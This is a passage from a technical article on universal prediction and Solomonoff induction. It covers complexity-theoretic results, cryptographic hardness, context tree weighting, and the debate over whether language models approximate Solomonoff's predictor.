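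In their own sketch, Impagliazzo and Levin measure M_t(x) with random samples of the inputs. If one input in 2^300 prints x, a sample needs about 2^300 inputs to be likely to include one that prints x. A simple formula with random coefficients can describe a sample this large, using a 300-bit number to label each member. The program looks for a label whose input prints x by trying to invert the formula and the computer together, and it repeats the search with shorter and shorter labels. For at least two thirds of the possible formulas, the length of the shortest label it finds is within 3 bits of −log₂ M_t(x).

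The 1990 paper left the detailed proofs for a later version. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) reports that, as a result, other researchers did not understand its ideas well. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) had already supplied a proof. "Pessiland" is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which typical problems are hard to solve but one-way functions do not exist, so there are neither fast algorithms nor cryptography. The 2023 paper shows that machine learning would still work well in Pessiland.

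The word "precisely" also leaves a technical gap. A function might be hard to invert for some input lengths and easy for others, and then neither cryptography nor universal prediction would work at every length. The two still cannot both work over the same range of lengths.

### Computational depth

Inverting a function "on typical outputs" is a weaker guarantee than Solomonoff's, because the inverter may fail on a small fraction of the texts that random programs print, and all of those texts could be by one author. Suppose it fails on one in a million of these texts. An author with a 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 random inputs, so the inverter fails on at most about 0.1% of that author's texts, but an author with a 1,000-bit program comes up so rarely that it could fail on all of theirs.

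The 2023 paper measures how bad this can be with computational depth, which is

depth of x = −log₂ M_t(x) − K(x)

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, with no time limit. (The papers define depth with the probability of printing exactly x and stopping.) Depth is the number of bits that unlimited time would save. A row of zeros is shallow because a short, fast program prints it. Coin tosses are also shallow because no program shortens them, however long it runs. A deep text has a short description that takes a very long time to unpack, such as a table of results from an enormous calculation.

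The prediction method in the 2023 paper takes time exponential in the depth of the text so far. By the slow growth law, a fast process with a short program almost never produces deep text, so the method is efficient when the author is such a process. But a fast author's program may contain a deep table that the author copies from. An author with an s-bit program can therefore write text with a depth of about s, and for such text the method is no better than brute force.

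### Predicting every efficient author

Hirahara and Nanashima removed this restriction in 2025 under a stronger assumption. Their predictor works for every author who has an s-bit program and finishes within t steps, and it runs in time polynomial in t. They assume that an efficient program can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. The approximation only has to lie between K(x) and slightly more than Kᵗ(x).

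The assumption would hold if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It would hold even if such problems were only easy on average. But the assumption implies that one-way functions do not exist, so most cryptographers believe it is false. The theorem still shows that a fast way to measure how far a text can be compressed would be enough for universal prediction.

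How much text does the predictor need? Let ε be the largest acceptable error in the probabilities for the next symbol, and let δ be the share of positions at which the predictor may do worse than that. For a million-bit author who writes one bit at a time, with ε and δ both 0.1, the numbers of symbols are roughly as follows, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors:

| | Formula | Symbols needed |
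|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any predictor, even with unlimited time | s/ε² + s/δ | 110 million |
| Predictor that receives the length of the text in advance | s/(ε²δ) | 1 billion |
| Predictor whose running time is also polynomial in 1/δ | s/(ε⁶δ⁵) | 10^17 |

If δ stays fixed, the second row matches the minimum up to a constant factor. The third row amounts to about 12,500 terabytes of text.

The predictor in the second row divides the text into blocks. It gives all the finished blocks to the programs as free information, called advice, and requires them to reproduce only the beginning of the current block. This limits both the running time and the loss:

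- **Running time.** The depth of the whole text is at most about s. Hirahara and Nanashima prove a chain rule under which the depths of the blocks, each measured with the earlier blocks as advice, add up to at most the depth of the whole text plus about log t per block. With s/log t blocks, the average depth is only a small multiple of log t. Time exponential in log t is just a power of t.
- **Loss.** A similar sum limits the predictor's total excess loss to about s plus log t per block, which again averages a small multiple of log t per block. If each block has (log t)/(ε²δ) symbols, the average excess per symbol is about ε²δ. At most a share δ of the positions can then have an excess above ε², and an excess of ε² keeps the probabilities within about ε of the true ones.

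With a limit of about a trillion steps, log₂ t is 40. The million-bit author then needs 25,000 blocks of 40,000 symbols, or the billion symbols shown in the table.

### Matching any efficient predictor without assumptions

A second theorem in the 2025 paper, which needs no unproved assumption, describes a family of polynomial-time predictors. If any efficient method predicts a source's next bit to within a fixed accuracy at most positions, some member of this family does too.

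The predictor samples random programs and gives them the earlier blocks as free extra input, known as advice. It keeps each program whose output begins with the bits seen so far in the current block, and reads the next bit from that output. The current block is short, so a reasonable share of the programs pass this test. If a source has a good efficient predictor, random sampling can produce that predictor's program, so the mixture of programs predicts nearly as well.

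In every block, the mixture again loses as many extra bits as there are in the rival predictor's program. If that program is 1,000 bits long and we want to lose at most 0.1 extra bits per symbol, each block must be about 10,000 bits long. Reproducing most of such a block by chance could take around 2^10,000 attempts. The number of attempts per symbol does not grow with the length of the text, so the method counts as polynomial time, but nobody could run it. Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that the hidden constant may make the method too slow to be practical.

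The theorem is consistent with the existence of contrary and pseudorandom authors. A contrary author for one member of the family is slower than that member, but a member with a larger time allowance can predict it. No efficient predictor succeeds against a pseudorandom author, so the theorem does not guarantee successful prediction in that case.

Hirahara and Nanashima also showed that a source has an efficient predictor exactly when its text compresses almost to its entropy, using a code for each block that may depend on all the blocks before it. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the known proof covers only fixed levels of accuracy, because the running time grows too fast as the permitted error shrinks. They add that the theory does not yet give guarantees for particular language models.

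### Drawing samples without being able to condition on the text

Cryptography also rules out much more modest goals than universal prediction. Goldberg and colleagues rank five learning tasks. In the easiest, the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing when it labels random examples according to a random efficient rule. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can do this for every such rule. Machine learning succeeds in practice because it does not have to handle every rule.

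*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows what remains possible with a narrower set of rules. It starts from the fact that the time-bounded universal distribution is easy to sample but hard to condition on. A computer can draw a sample by generating a random program and running it for t steps. But to condition on a text x, it must find programs that print x, which no efficient method can do in general if one-way functions exist.

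Suppose numbers between 0 and 1 arrive one at a time, and a learner must decide whether each is above a single unknown threshold. If an adversary could choose each number in response to the learner's guesses, it could always pick one in the range still in doubt and force endless mistakes. Voitovych and colleagues assume instead that an unknown efficient process generates the numbers without reacting to the learner, and that the threshold is fixed in advance. The learner can then learn the threshold even if the process is pseudorandom and nobody can predict the next number.

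The learner first draws whole sequences from the universal distribution and uses them to choose a limited set of candidate rules. These samples are useful because, by dominance, anything likely under the true process is not too unlikely under the universal distribution. The learner then weights each rule and lowers its weight whenever it makes a mistake, much as posterior weights fall after a bad prediction.

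Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the process. Up to a constant factor, the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at most

d log T + d × K² × 2^K

where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the rules, the largest number of examples that they can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1. The running time is polynomial in the time the process takes, but the limit on mistakes grows very fast with K. A 20-bit process already gives about 400 million. A learner that takes time exponential in T can replace the second term with d × K, which is 20. This is the familiar exchange between computing time and loss, and it leaves the efficient version useful only for processes with extremely short programs.

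An efficient learner could do far better if it could condition on the past, which is possible when the list of possible authors has a suitable structure. *Learning with Simulators* gives the example of a linear dynamical system, in which each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state plus random noise. A mixture over all possible matrices, with bell-shaped prior weights, is easy to condition because the posterior weights have simple formulas. The learner can then calculate its predictions, though it is no longer universal.

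### Hardness assumptions in December 2026

The case against efficient universal prediction rests on one-way functions, and AI has recently refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26, 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), it came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), gives a method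 that takes 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n.

Whether P equals NP and whether one-way functions exist are both open questions. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P and NP differ.

One-way functions may still exist after this refutation because they need only superpolynomial hardness. The time to invert them must eventually exceed every fixed power of n, but it need not be exponential. If a better attack appears, users can choose longer keys, and the table shows how much longer they would have to be:

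| Steps the attack needs for an n-bit key | Steps for a 128-bit key | Key length that requires 2^128 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 2^128 | 128 bits |
| 2^(n/2) | 2^64 | 256 bits |
| 2^(√n) | about 2,500 | 16,384 bits |
| n³ | about 2 million | 7 trillion bits |

The attack in the third row is subexponential, but a key of 16,384 bits restores the original security with a tolerable amount of extra computation. Longer keys are no real defence against the polynomial attack in the last row, because the honest user's work also grows with the key.

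A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't necessarily give a faster way to invert a hash. To use it, an attacker has to translate the hash computation into a 3-SAT problem, which adds variables for the intermediate steps. If a 128-bit key became a problem with 50,000 variables, an algorithm that took 2^(√n) steps for n variables would need about 2^224 steps, far more than trying all 2^128 keys. The hypothesis never implied that one-way functions exist, because it was about the hardest instances of 3-SAT, while cryptography needs typical instances to be hard.

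AI systems have also attacked particular cryptographic schemes. *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* (Paganini, July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found two new attacks. One targets a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, a loss of 8 to 10 bits of security. The other targets HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. According to Anthropic, the model worked mostly autonomously, and each result cost roughly $100,000 to develop.

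Neither attack breaks a system in use. The HAWK attack still takes exponential time and roughly halves the bits of security, as in the second row of the table. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that doubling the key size could in theory repair the scheme but would make it less efficient. These attacks are evidence that AI can find weaknesses that human experts missed, and they reduce confidence in newer schemes. Universal prediction would require a general method for inverting functions, and the attacks are not evidence that one exists.

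Even the loss of all public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, would not make an efficient universal predictor possible. Public-key encryption needs more than a one-way function. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* notes that quantum computers could break most of the public-key encryption in use today, and that its replacements may also prove insecure. In a remark on Simon Willison's blog (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green mentioned the possibility that we live in "Minicrypt", Impagliazzo's name for a world with one-way functions but no public-key encryption. Pseudorandom authors would still exist in Minicrypt, so efficient universal prediction would still be impossible.

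No advance in algorithms can make Solomonoff's original predictor computable. The proofs by Turing and Putnam allow unlimited computing time, so they hold however fast computers become. If P turned out to equal NP, a computer could estimate M_t(x) in time polynomial in t, and a sufficiently good method might make this practical for a limit of a trillion steps. But the computer could not determine how much the programs that need more time than the limit would add to M(x).

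## Building a predictor that can be run

There are two main ways to turn the mixture formula into a working program. One is to restrict the list of authors until a computer can add up the mixture exactly. The other is to train a neural network on text from many sources, which moves its predictions towards the mixture without anyone listing the authors. A network can cover far more authors than the exact method, which is limited to simple ones, but it lacks the exact method's guarantee for every text.

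### Context tree weighting

Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published context tree weighting, or CTW, in 1995. In its basic form it predicts a string of 0s and 1s. Each author on its list sets the probability of the next bit from the last few bits, and how many it uses can depend on what those bits are. One author might use only the last bit if it is a 1, but the last two bits if it is a 0. Such an author is a tree that branches on the last bit, then on the bit before that, and so on down to a maximum depth D. Each leaf stands for a context, the recent bits that lead to it, and holds a probability for the next bit.

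There are 2 possible trees of depth 1 or less, 5 of depth 2 or less, and 458,330 of depth 5 or less. At a maximum depth of 24, the number of trees has about three million digits. Each tree also has infinitely many settings for its leaf probabilities. CTW still calculates the exact mixture, because it has shortcuts for summing over both the trees and the settings.

The shortcut for the probabilities is a formula called the Krichevsky–Trofimov or KT estimator. If a context has so far been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones, the estimated probability of another 0 is

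(a + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

This equals the mixture prediction over every possible value of the leaf's probability, with a prior that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. After four 0s and no 1s, the estimated probability of another 0 is 0.9. By the chain rule, the probability of the four 0s is 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 ≈ 0.273.

For the trees, the prior weight comes from coin tosses. Starting from the root, a fair coin decides whether each node stays a leaf or splits into two longer contexts, and nodes at depth D never split. Let P_KT(s) be the KT probability of all the bits that followed context s. The mixture's probability for those bits is

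P(s) = ½ P_KT(s) + ½ P(0s) × P(1s)

where 0s and 1s are the context s with one earlier bit added. At depth D, P(s) is just P_KT(s). The second term is a product because the coin tosses below one branch do not affect those below the other, so the sum over all pairs of subtrees equals one sum times the other. Applying the formula from the deepest contexts up to the root gives the exact mixture over every tree.

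Take the string 01010101 with a maximum depth of 1, and suppose that the bit before the string was a 1:

| | Tree that ignores the last bit | Tree that uses the last bit |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Counts | four 0s and four 1s | four 0s after a 1, four 1s after a 0 |
| Probability of the string | 0.00107 | 0.273 × 0.273 = 0.0748 |
| Posterior weight | 0.014 | 0.986 |
| Probability that the next bit is 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

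The mixture gives the string a probability of 0.0379, a loss of 4.7 bits, compared with 8 bits for a fair coin. It gives a probability of 0.894 that the next symbol is 0.

A new bit changes the counts only in the contexts that match the bits just before it, one for each length from 0 to D. The program therefore updates D + 1 nodes per bit, or 25 at a depth of 24, however long the text is.

The usual limit on the mixture's loss applies too. A tree with k leaves needs at most 2k − 1 coin tosses, which add one bit each to the limit. Learning a leaf's probability adds at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits if its context has occurred n times. For an author with 10 contexts and a text of a million bits, CTW loses at most about 112 bits more than a predictor that knew the tree and all its probabilities from the start.

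### Patterns that CTW misses

CTW cannot learn a pattern that depends on anything outside its window. Suppose every hundredth bit of a text is 1 and the rest are 0, and the maximum depth is 24. For the last 76 bits of each cycle, the previous 24 bits are all 0s, so CTW cannot predict when the 1 will come. At best, it gives a 1 a probability of 1/76 each time, which loses about 7.7 bits per cycle, or 77,000 bits over a text of a million bits. A short program could count to 100 and predict the whole text perfectly.

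A depth of 99 would solve this case, but no fixed depth is enough for Putnam's row of objects with red ones at the prime-numbered positions, or for a text that quotes one of its own earlier chapters.

An experiment by Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, shows how much the choice of list matters. They picked 48 sequences from a collection of 11,250 deterministic rules, gave several predictors the first 16 bits of each, and scored them on the next 64. CTW with a depth of 8 got 54% of the bits right, hardly better than guessing. An equally weighted mixture of all the rules in the collection that fitted the first 16 bits got 75%. The mixture had the true rule on its list, an advantage nobody has with real text.

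The mixture that gave shorter programs more weight scored only 65%. This does not contradict Solomonoff's theory, because favoring short programs improves the average score only if sources with shorter programs are more common. The 48 targets came in equal numbers from four families of rules, regardless of how short their programs were.

### Why log loss leads a network to the mixture

A developer who can't list the authors may still have plenty of their writing. Suppose each training text comes from an author drawn at random according to the prior weights. The probability of drawing a particular text x is then the sum over authors of P(a) × P(x | a), which is exactly the mixture's probability P(x). If a network gives the text a probability Q(x), its average total log loss is

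Σ P(x) log₂ (1/Q(x)) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

As with single words, the loss is the entropy H(P) plus a KL divergence, an identity that Li and Teng (2026) use to analyse trained predictors in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. The loss is lowest when Q equals P, so the network with the lowest possible loss gives every text the mixture's probability. By the chain rule, the probability it gives to w as the next word after x is P(xw)/P(x), the mixture prediction.

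The recipe writer, the chemist and the satirist show how this happens without a list. Imagine a million training pages, with 600,000 by the recipe writer, 300,000 by the chemist and 100,000 by the satirist. Using the likelihoods from the earlier example, the same opening about heating a liquid appears on these pages:

| | Pages with the opening | Of these, pages where "stir" comes next |
|---|---|---|
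| Recipe writer | 1,200 | 600 |
| Chemist | 1,200 | 240 |
| Satirist | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 2,500 | 850 |

Because the pages have no names on them, the network must give the same prediction for all 2,500. Log loss is lowest when that prediction matches the frequency, 850/2,500 = 0.34, which is also the number Bayes' rule gave. The two agree because the pages with the opening are already divided among the authors in proportion to their posterior weights, so counting what comes next gives the same weighted average.

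The example also shows that a network's prior weight for each author is that author's share of the training data, whether or not the author has a short program.

### Conditions on the result

The derivation requires a network large enough to represent the mixture, unlimited training text, and a training method that finds the best parameters. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, call the assumptions about the network and its training "unrealistic". Most prompts longer than a sentence or two never occur in the training data, so a real network cannot predict by counting what came next. It has to generalise from similar prompts, and the derivation does not specify how.

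The prompt also has to resemble the training data. A text that never appears in training adds nothing to the average loss, so the network can predict anything after it without penalty.

Li and Teng calculated how much worse an imperfect network can be than the ideal mixture. Let η be the network's excess loss over the mixture, in bits per text, averaged over the training distribution. The excess is also η when averaged over authors according to their prior weights, but it can be as large as about η/w for a single author with prior weight *w*.

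They prove this with a network that fails only after a rare opening. Suppose one author's texts always start with an opening that appears in one training text in a million. The network predicts perfectly everywhere else, but after this opening it treats the next 10,000 bits as coin tosses. The average training loss rises by at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits per text, which a developer would probably never notice. On that author's texts, the exact mixture would lose at most log₂(1/w) bits more than the author's own predictions, where w is the author's prior weight. If w is one in a million, that is about 20 bits, compared with up to 10,000 for the network.

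Raising the share of a neglected group of authors reduces the danger. If the group makes up 1% of a new training set, and the network's average loss is again within 0.01 bits of the ideal for that set, then by Li and Teng's theorem its average loss on the group's texts exceeds that of the best mixture for that group alone by at most about 12 bits. This limit does not depend on how rare the authors were before. That is why targeted data collection works, though the theorem does not identify which authors are missing.

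### Networks trained on random programs

The same argument implies that a network trained on the output of random programs should move towards Solomonoff's predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this with text from a time-bounded universal distribution. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output from an alphabet of 17.

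Most random programs print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues produced 137 times as many interesting programs by choosing instructions with unequal probabilities. They proved that the distribution stays universal as long as every program can still occur and a few mild conditions hold. Changing the probabilities has the same effect as switching to a different universal machine.

They trained five kinds of network in three sizes. The five kinds included Transformers, the design behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older design that processes a text one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. The largest Transformer had only six layers.

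Nobody can calculate the ideal prediction for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues first trained the networks on a source for which the exact mixture is known. They drew random context trees up to 24 levels deep and generated 256 bits from each one. CTW is the best possible predictor for this source. The largest Transformer matched CTW's average loss over 6,000 new sequences, and its predictions on an example sequence were almost identical to CTW's. The largest LSTM came close. Simple recurrent networks and a version of them with a memory tape did worst. Within every design, larger networks did better.

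This is good evidence that ordinary training can find the mixture prediction when the conditions hold. But on longer sequences of 1,024 bits, from the same kind of trees, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the cause may be the way these Transformers numbered the positions in a text. In training, the position numbers never went above 256. CTW has no such limit, because its calculation is the same at every position.

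The results on random programs are harder to interpret. Every network, without seeing the program that printed the text, had a lower loss than a limit based on that program's length with redundant instructions removed. Many programs can print the same text, and the ideal predictor adds up the weights of all of them, so its loss may be far below this limit. A network could therefore have a loss below the limit and still be far from the ideal.

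Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether practice on random programs helps with other problems. Transformers trained on the program outputs gained a little accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. LSTMs gained the most on the context-tree sequences. Random programs evidently contain some patterns that are useful elsewhere, but the researchers point out that books, code and conversations are much better training data for human purposes.

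### Choosing between the two methods

CTW is the better choice when the next symbol depends on a short stretch of recent symbols, or when a user needs a limit on the loss that holds for every text. It needs no training and starts learning at the first symbol. CTW is inadequate on its own for ordinary language, where much depends on meaning and on things mentioned pages earlier, so a network is the only practical option there.

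A program can also combine the network and CTW by treating them as two authors with prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture's total loss exceeds the network's by at most 0.15 bits and CTW's by at most 3.32 bits. If the network predicts an unusual text badly, the weight shifts to CTW.

### The argument that language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor

Language models train on text from an enormous range of sources, so several researchers have asked whether they approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Young and Witbrock hypothesized in 2024 that Transformers approximate it better than any other existing method, but they ran no experiments.

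Young and Witbrock suggest that an untrained network may contain something close to every program, and that training gives more weight to the useful ones, much as Bayes' rule does. Part of their argument is that Transformers can in principle imitate any computer. They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that would perform about as well as the whole if trained alone.

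This goes well beyond the evidence. The lottery ticket hypothesis is about subnetworks that are easy to train for a particular task, and it does not imply that a network contains all programs or weights them by length. Young and Witbrock also imagine averaging the parameters of networks that imitate different programs, but averaging two networks' parameters does not generally average their predictions. They acknowledge that the programs would all have to use the same neurons for memory.

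They acknowledge other difficulties. Transformers generalise worse on tasks that require more powerful kinds of computation, and a network with finite precision has finite memory. A Transformer might therefore be closer to a mixture over simpler machines, such as finite-state automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. That version seems more plausible, and it fits the success with context trees.

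The design of the Transformer does not settle the question either. Its central operation, attention, takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, which resembles averaging over authors by posterior weight. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) shows that attention calculates a Bayesian average only under particular assumptions about the network's internal quantities. Even then, the average may not contain enough information for a good prediction. For example, an even chance of 0 or 2 has the same average as a certain 1. The network's final stage must also use the information correctly.

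### Wan and Mei's proof

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) go further and claim to have proved that training approximates Solomonoff's prior and that next-token prediction approximates his predictor.

Their proof turns a language model into a family of programs. For any text x, they use the model and arithmetic coding to compress x into a short code. Each program consists of this code, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed that determines how the text continues. The model's parameters are part of the universal machine, so they do not count towards the program's length. Adding up 2^(−length) over all the seeds gives a total, M̄(x), that a computer can estimate.

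Two parts of the argument are sound. These programs are among those in Solomonoff's sum, so M̄(x) cannot exceed M(x) for that machine. The code's length is also close to the model's log loss, so the predictions based on M̄, once rescaled to add up to 1, are almost the same as the model's own.

The missing step is to show that M̄(x) is close to M(x). Wan and Mei observe that M̄(x) rises as the model's loss falls, but a rising lower limit may stay far below the true value. The construction reproduces the predictions of any model it starts with, good or bad, including one that treats every bit as a fair coin toss. For a million alternating bits, that model's M̄ is below 2^(−1,000,000), while M is at least 2^(−300) if a 300-bit program prints the text. The predictions based on M̄ are then as useless as the coin model's.

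One of their formulas makes the problem worse by adding about 2 extra bits of code for every token, although arithmetic coding adds fewer than 2 extra bits for a whole text. Taken literally, the formula would make M̄ fall behind M by a further factor of about four at each token. Rescaling the predictions cancels the mistake, but the formula still contradicts the claim that M̄ approaches M.

According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version by the same two authors calls M̄ a "surrogate" and states its closeness to M as an assumption. That description is right, because what has been proved holds for any predictor, and a language model would approximate a Solomonoff predictor only if the assumed closeness were true.

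Putting the parameters into the machine also leaves their size uncounted. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) reports that very large models compress worse than small ones once their size is counted, although small trained Transformers still beat standard compression programs. A machine containing a model's parameters is a legitimate universal machine, but, as Sterkenburg objects, any prediction method is close to the ideal for some machine designed around it.

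Wan and Mei also derived a practical method from their theory. When a prompt includes worked examples, they recommend choosing ones where the model gives the correct answer a low probability. This worked better than choosing high-probability examples in all 12 comparisons, across four models and three text classification tasks. The largest gain was from 77% to 90% in detecting spam messages, and the smallest was 0.1 percentage points. The method seems useful, but almost any theory of learning predicts that people and machines learn more from examples they would have got wrong.

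### The case against, and tests on 26 models

Zenil and colleagues reply that nothing in log loss favours short programs. The best predictor under log loss matches the distribution of its training data. If the data come from random programs, as in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment, short programs get more weight because the researchers put that preference into the data. With human writing, the prior weights depend on what people wrote and what the developer collected. Their point follows from the derivation above, and Wan and Mei's construction does not refute it.

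The reply does not settle what a particular trained network does. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn something like Solomonoff's method internally. They also exclude systems such as Fable and Astra from their claim because they no longer regard these systems as purely statistical language models.

Zenil and colleagues then tested 26 open models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on predicting sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. For comparison, they listed 177,591 simple programs that print such sequences, including programs that repeat a pattern and programs that calculate each digit from the last one or two.

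One test compared the models with the KT estimator, which here counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this estimator a prior weight of 0.1 can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, every model was further behind than that on its worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

The 3.32 bits depends on a weight that the researchers chose. If Solomonoff's predictor gives the counting method a weight of one in a thousand, it could fall 10 bits behind without breaking its guarantee, which requires that the gap eventually stops growing. Zenil and colleagues therefore followed six models for up to 256 digits. For three of them, the gap levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits, as it would for a mixture. For the other three, it kept growing, roughly in proportion to the number of digits raised to a power between 0.26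 and 0.59.

The growing gaps are the study's best evidence against the Solomonoff claim, although 256 digits is a short text. Even so, mixing any of these models with the counting method would give it the 3.32-bit guarantee and add at most 0.15 bits to its loss. The lack of a guarantee is therefore weak evidence about how well the models predict ordinary text.

Another test was whether each model's predictions could be a mixture of the 177,591 programs with any weights. In 80 of 91 trials they could not, because the models gave some probability to continuations that none of the programs would print. Solomonoff's own predictor would fail this test too, because it includes every other computable author and so also gives those continuations some probability. Zenil and colleagues concede that any model not confined to those programs must fail.

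They also trained a small network on sequences from the listed programs and found that it fell 112 bits behind the counting method. The network was trained to match a mixture of programs that never make random choices. An exact version of that mixture would assign zero probability to a sequence of random digits, making its loss infinite, so the network's poor score does not show that it failed to match the mixture.

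### What would settle the dispute

Both sides agree that predicting with the distribution of the training data gives the lowest log loss. They disagree about whether a trained model also favours continuations with shorter programs. How well the model compresses text doesn't show whether it has this preference, because context tree weighting (CTW) compresses many sources well without considering programs.

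Zenil and colleagues propose testing models on sequences that look equally regular to an ordinary compressor but come from programs of different lengths. The sequences would also have to be unfamiliar. After "2, 4, 6, 8", for example, a model may continue with "10" or with "who do we appreciate", from a well-known chant. The chant takes a longer program, but a Solomonoff predictor given the same training data would also take it into account. Young and Witbrock rightly say that models should be compared with such a predictor.

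A better test would use many pairs of new rules that produce the same opening and then differ. If one rule's shortest program is 10 bits shorter, a Solomonoff predictor should favour its continuation by about 1,000 to 1. Each additional bit of difference should double the odds, on average, across pairs with a wide range of lengths. The choice of universal machine could shift each pair's odds by a limited amount, so researchers would have to choose the machine in advance. They would also have to use fast programs, because no efficient predictor can predict the output of a pseudorandom program. If the odds instead depended on how often similar patterns occur in the training data, the Solomonoff claim would be wrong for that model.

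To find out where any preference for short programs comes from, researchers could train two identical networks on the same set of programs, with short programs more common in one network's data and long programs more common in the other's. If the second network favoured long programs on new sequences, its preference would come from the data. If it still favoured short ones, the preference would come from the network's design or the training method.

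The nearest existing measurement is another of Zenil and colleagues' tests, which compares each model's loss with the length of the program behind the sequence. On their scale, 0 means that the loss depends on program length as it does for the exact mixture, and 1 means that it behaves like the counting method. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 1.42 for the smallest model to 0.08 for the largest. In the Gemma 4 family, it rose from 0.70 to 1.63. Putting spaces between the digits changed one Gemma model's score from 2.47 to −1.74. The score depends too heavily on spacing to settle the question for either side yet.

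## Testing whether a trained model weighs possible sources

Log loss rewards a network for predicting as the mixture does, but it doesn't determine how the network makes its predictions. The network could keep track of the possible authors and their weights, or it could use a shortcut that gives the same predictions. To find out which, researchers have trained networks on sources they chose themselves, measured what goes on inside networks, and checked whether the predictions of large language models are consistent with one another.

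### One set of predictions, many lists of authors

A predictor's outputs alone cannot show which authors it weighs, or whether it weighs any. Suppose a predictor gives the texts 00, 01, 10 and 11 a probability of 1/4 each. Both of these pairs of authors, with equal prior weights, would produce exactly that:

| Authors | Posterior weights after reading 0 | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
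| One starts at random and repeats, the other starts at random and alternates | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One always starts with 0, the other with 1, and both then toss a coin | 1 and 0 | 1/2 |

A program that always outputs 1/2 makes the same predictions with no authors at all.

Any distribution over texts of a given length is a mixture of authors, because we can list one author for each text, who is certain to write it, and set that author's prior weight to the text's probability. The claim that a language model is a mixture of authors is therefore true of every predictor. We can test it only if someone specifies the authors and their prior weights in advance.

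Even then, a shortcut may exist. The KT estimator, for example, matches a mixture over every possible coin just by counting heads and tails.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In in-context learning, a model adapts to the text in its prompt without any change to its parameters. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave "Polish" the highest probability. According to the paper, this happens because the model infers what type of document it is reading. Biographies often state a person's nationality after the name, so the examples lead the model to give more weight to biographies as the source, and therefore to predict "Polish".

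The jumps between examples, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", do not occur in biographies, so they are improbable under every author and may favour the wrong one. Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, the right author still ends up with the most weight if each example provides more evidence for that author than a jump can provide against it. Suppose each word favours the right author by 0.5 bits on average, and a jump can favour a wrong author by up to 3 bits. Ten-word examples then give a net gain of at least 2 bits each, so eight of them multiply the right author's relative weight by at least about 65,000. Five-word examples provide only 2.5 bits each, which a jump can outweigh, so the guarantee no longer holds.

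To test whether a trained model weighs possible sources, researchers trained small networks on about 10 million tokens from five hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and writes a symbol that depends on the current state. The networks then received prompts with up to 64 examples from one of the five models. With a 50-token vocabulary and 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 12-layer Transformer found the most likely next token 81% of the time, a 16-layer Transformer 85% and an LSTM 96%. The two Transformers had the same log loss on ordinary documents, so that loss does not fully determine how well a network learns from a prompt.

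A network trained on only one hidden Markov model did not improve with more examples, and neither did one trained on random transitions between tokens. The networks also failed on prompts from five new hidden Markov models, as we would expect from a mixture that does not include the true author.

The experiment supports the explanation only loosely, because Xie and colleagues measured accuracy and did not compare the networks' probabilities with the exact mixture's. They also found that reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%. An exact mixture's accuracy might also depend on the order, since it treats the whole prompt as a single document, but we would have to calculate its predictions to know how much.

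### Bayesian wind tunnels

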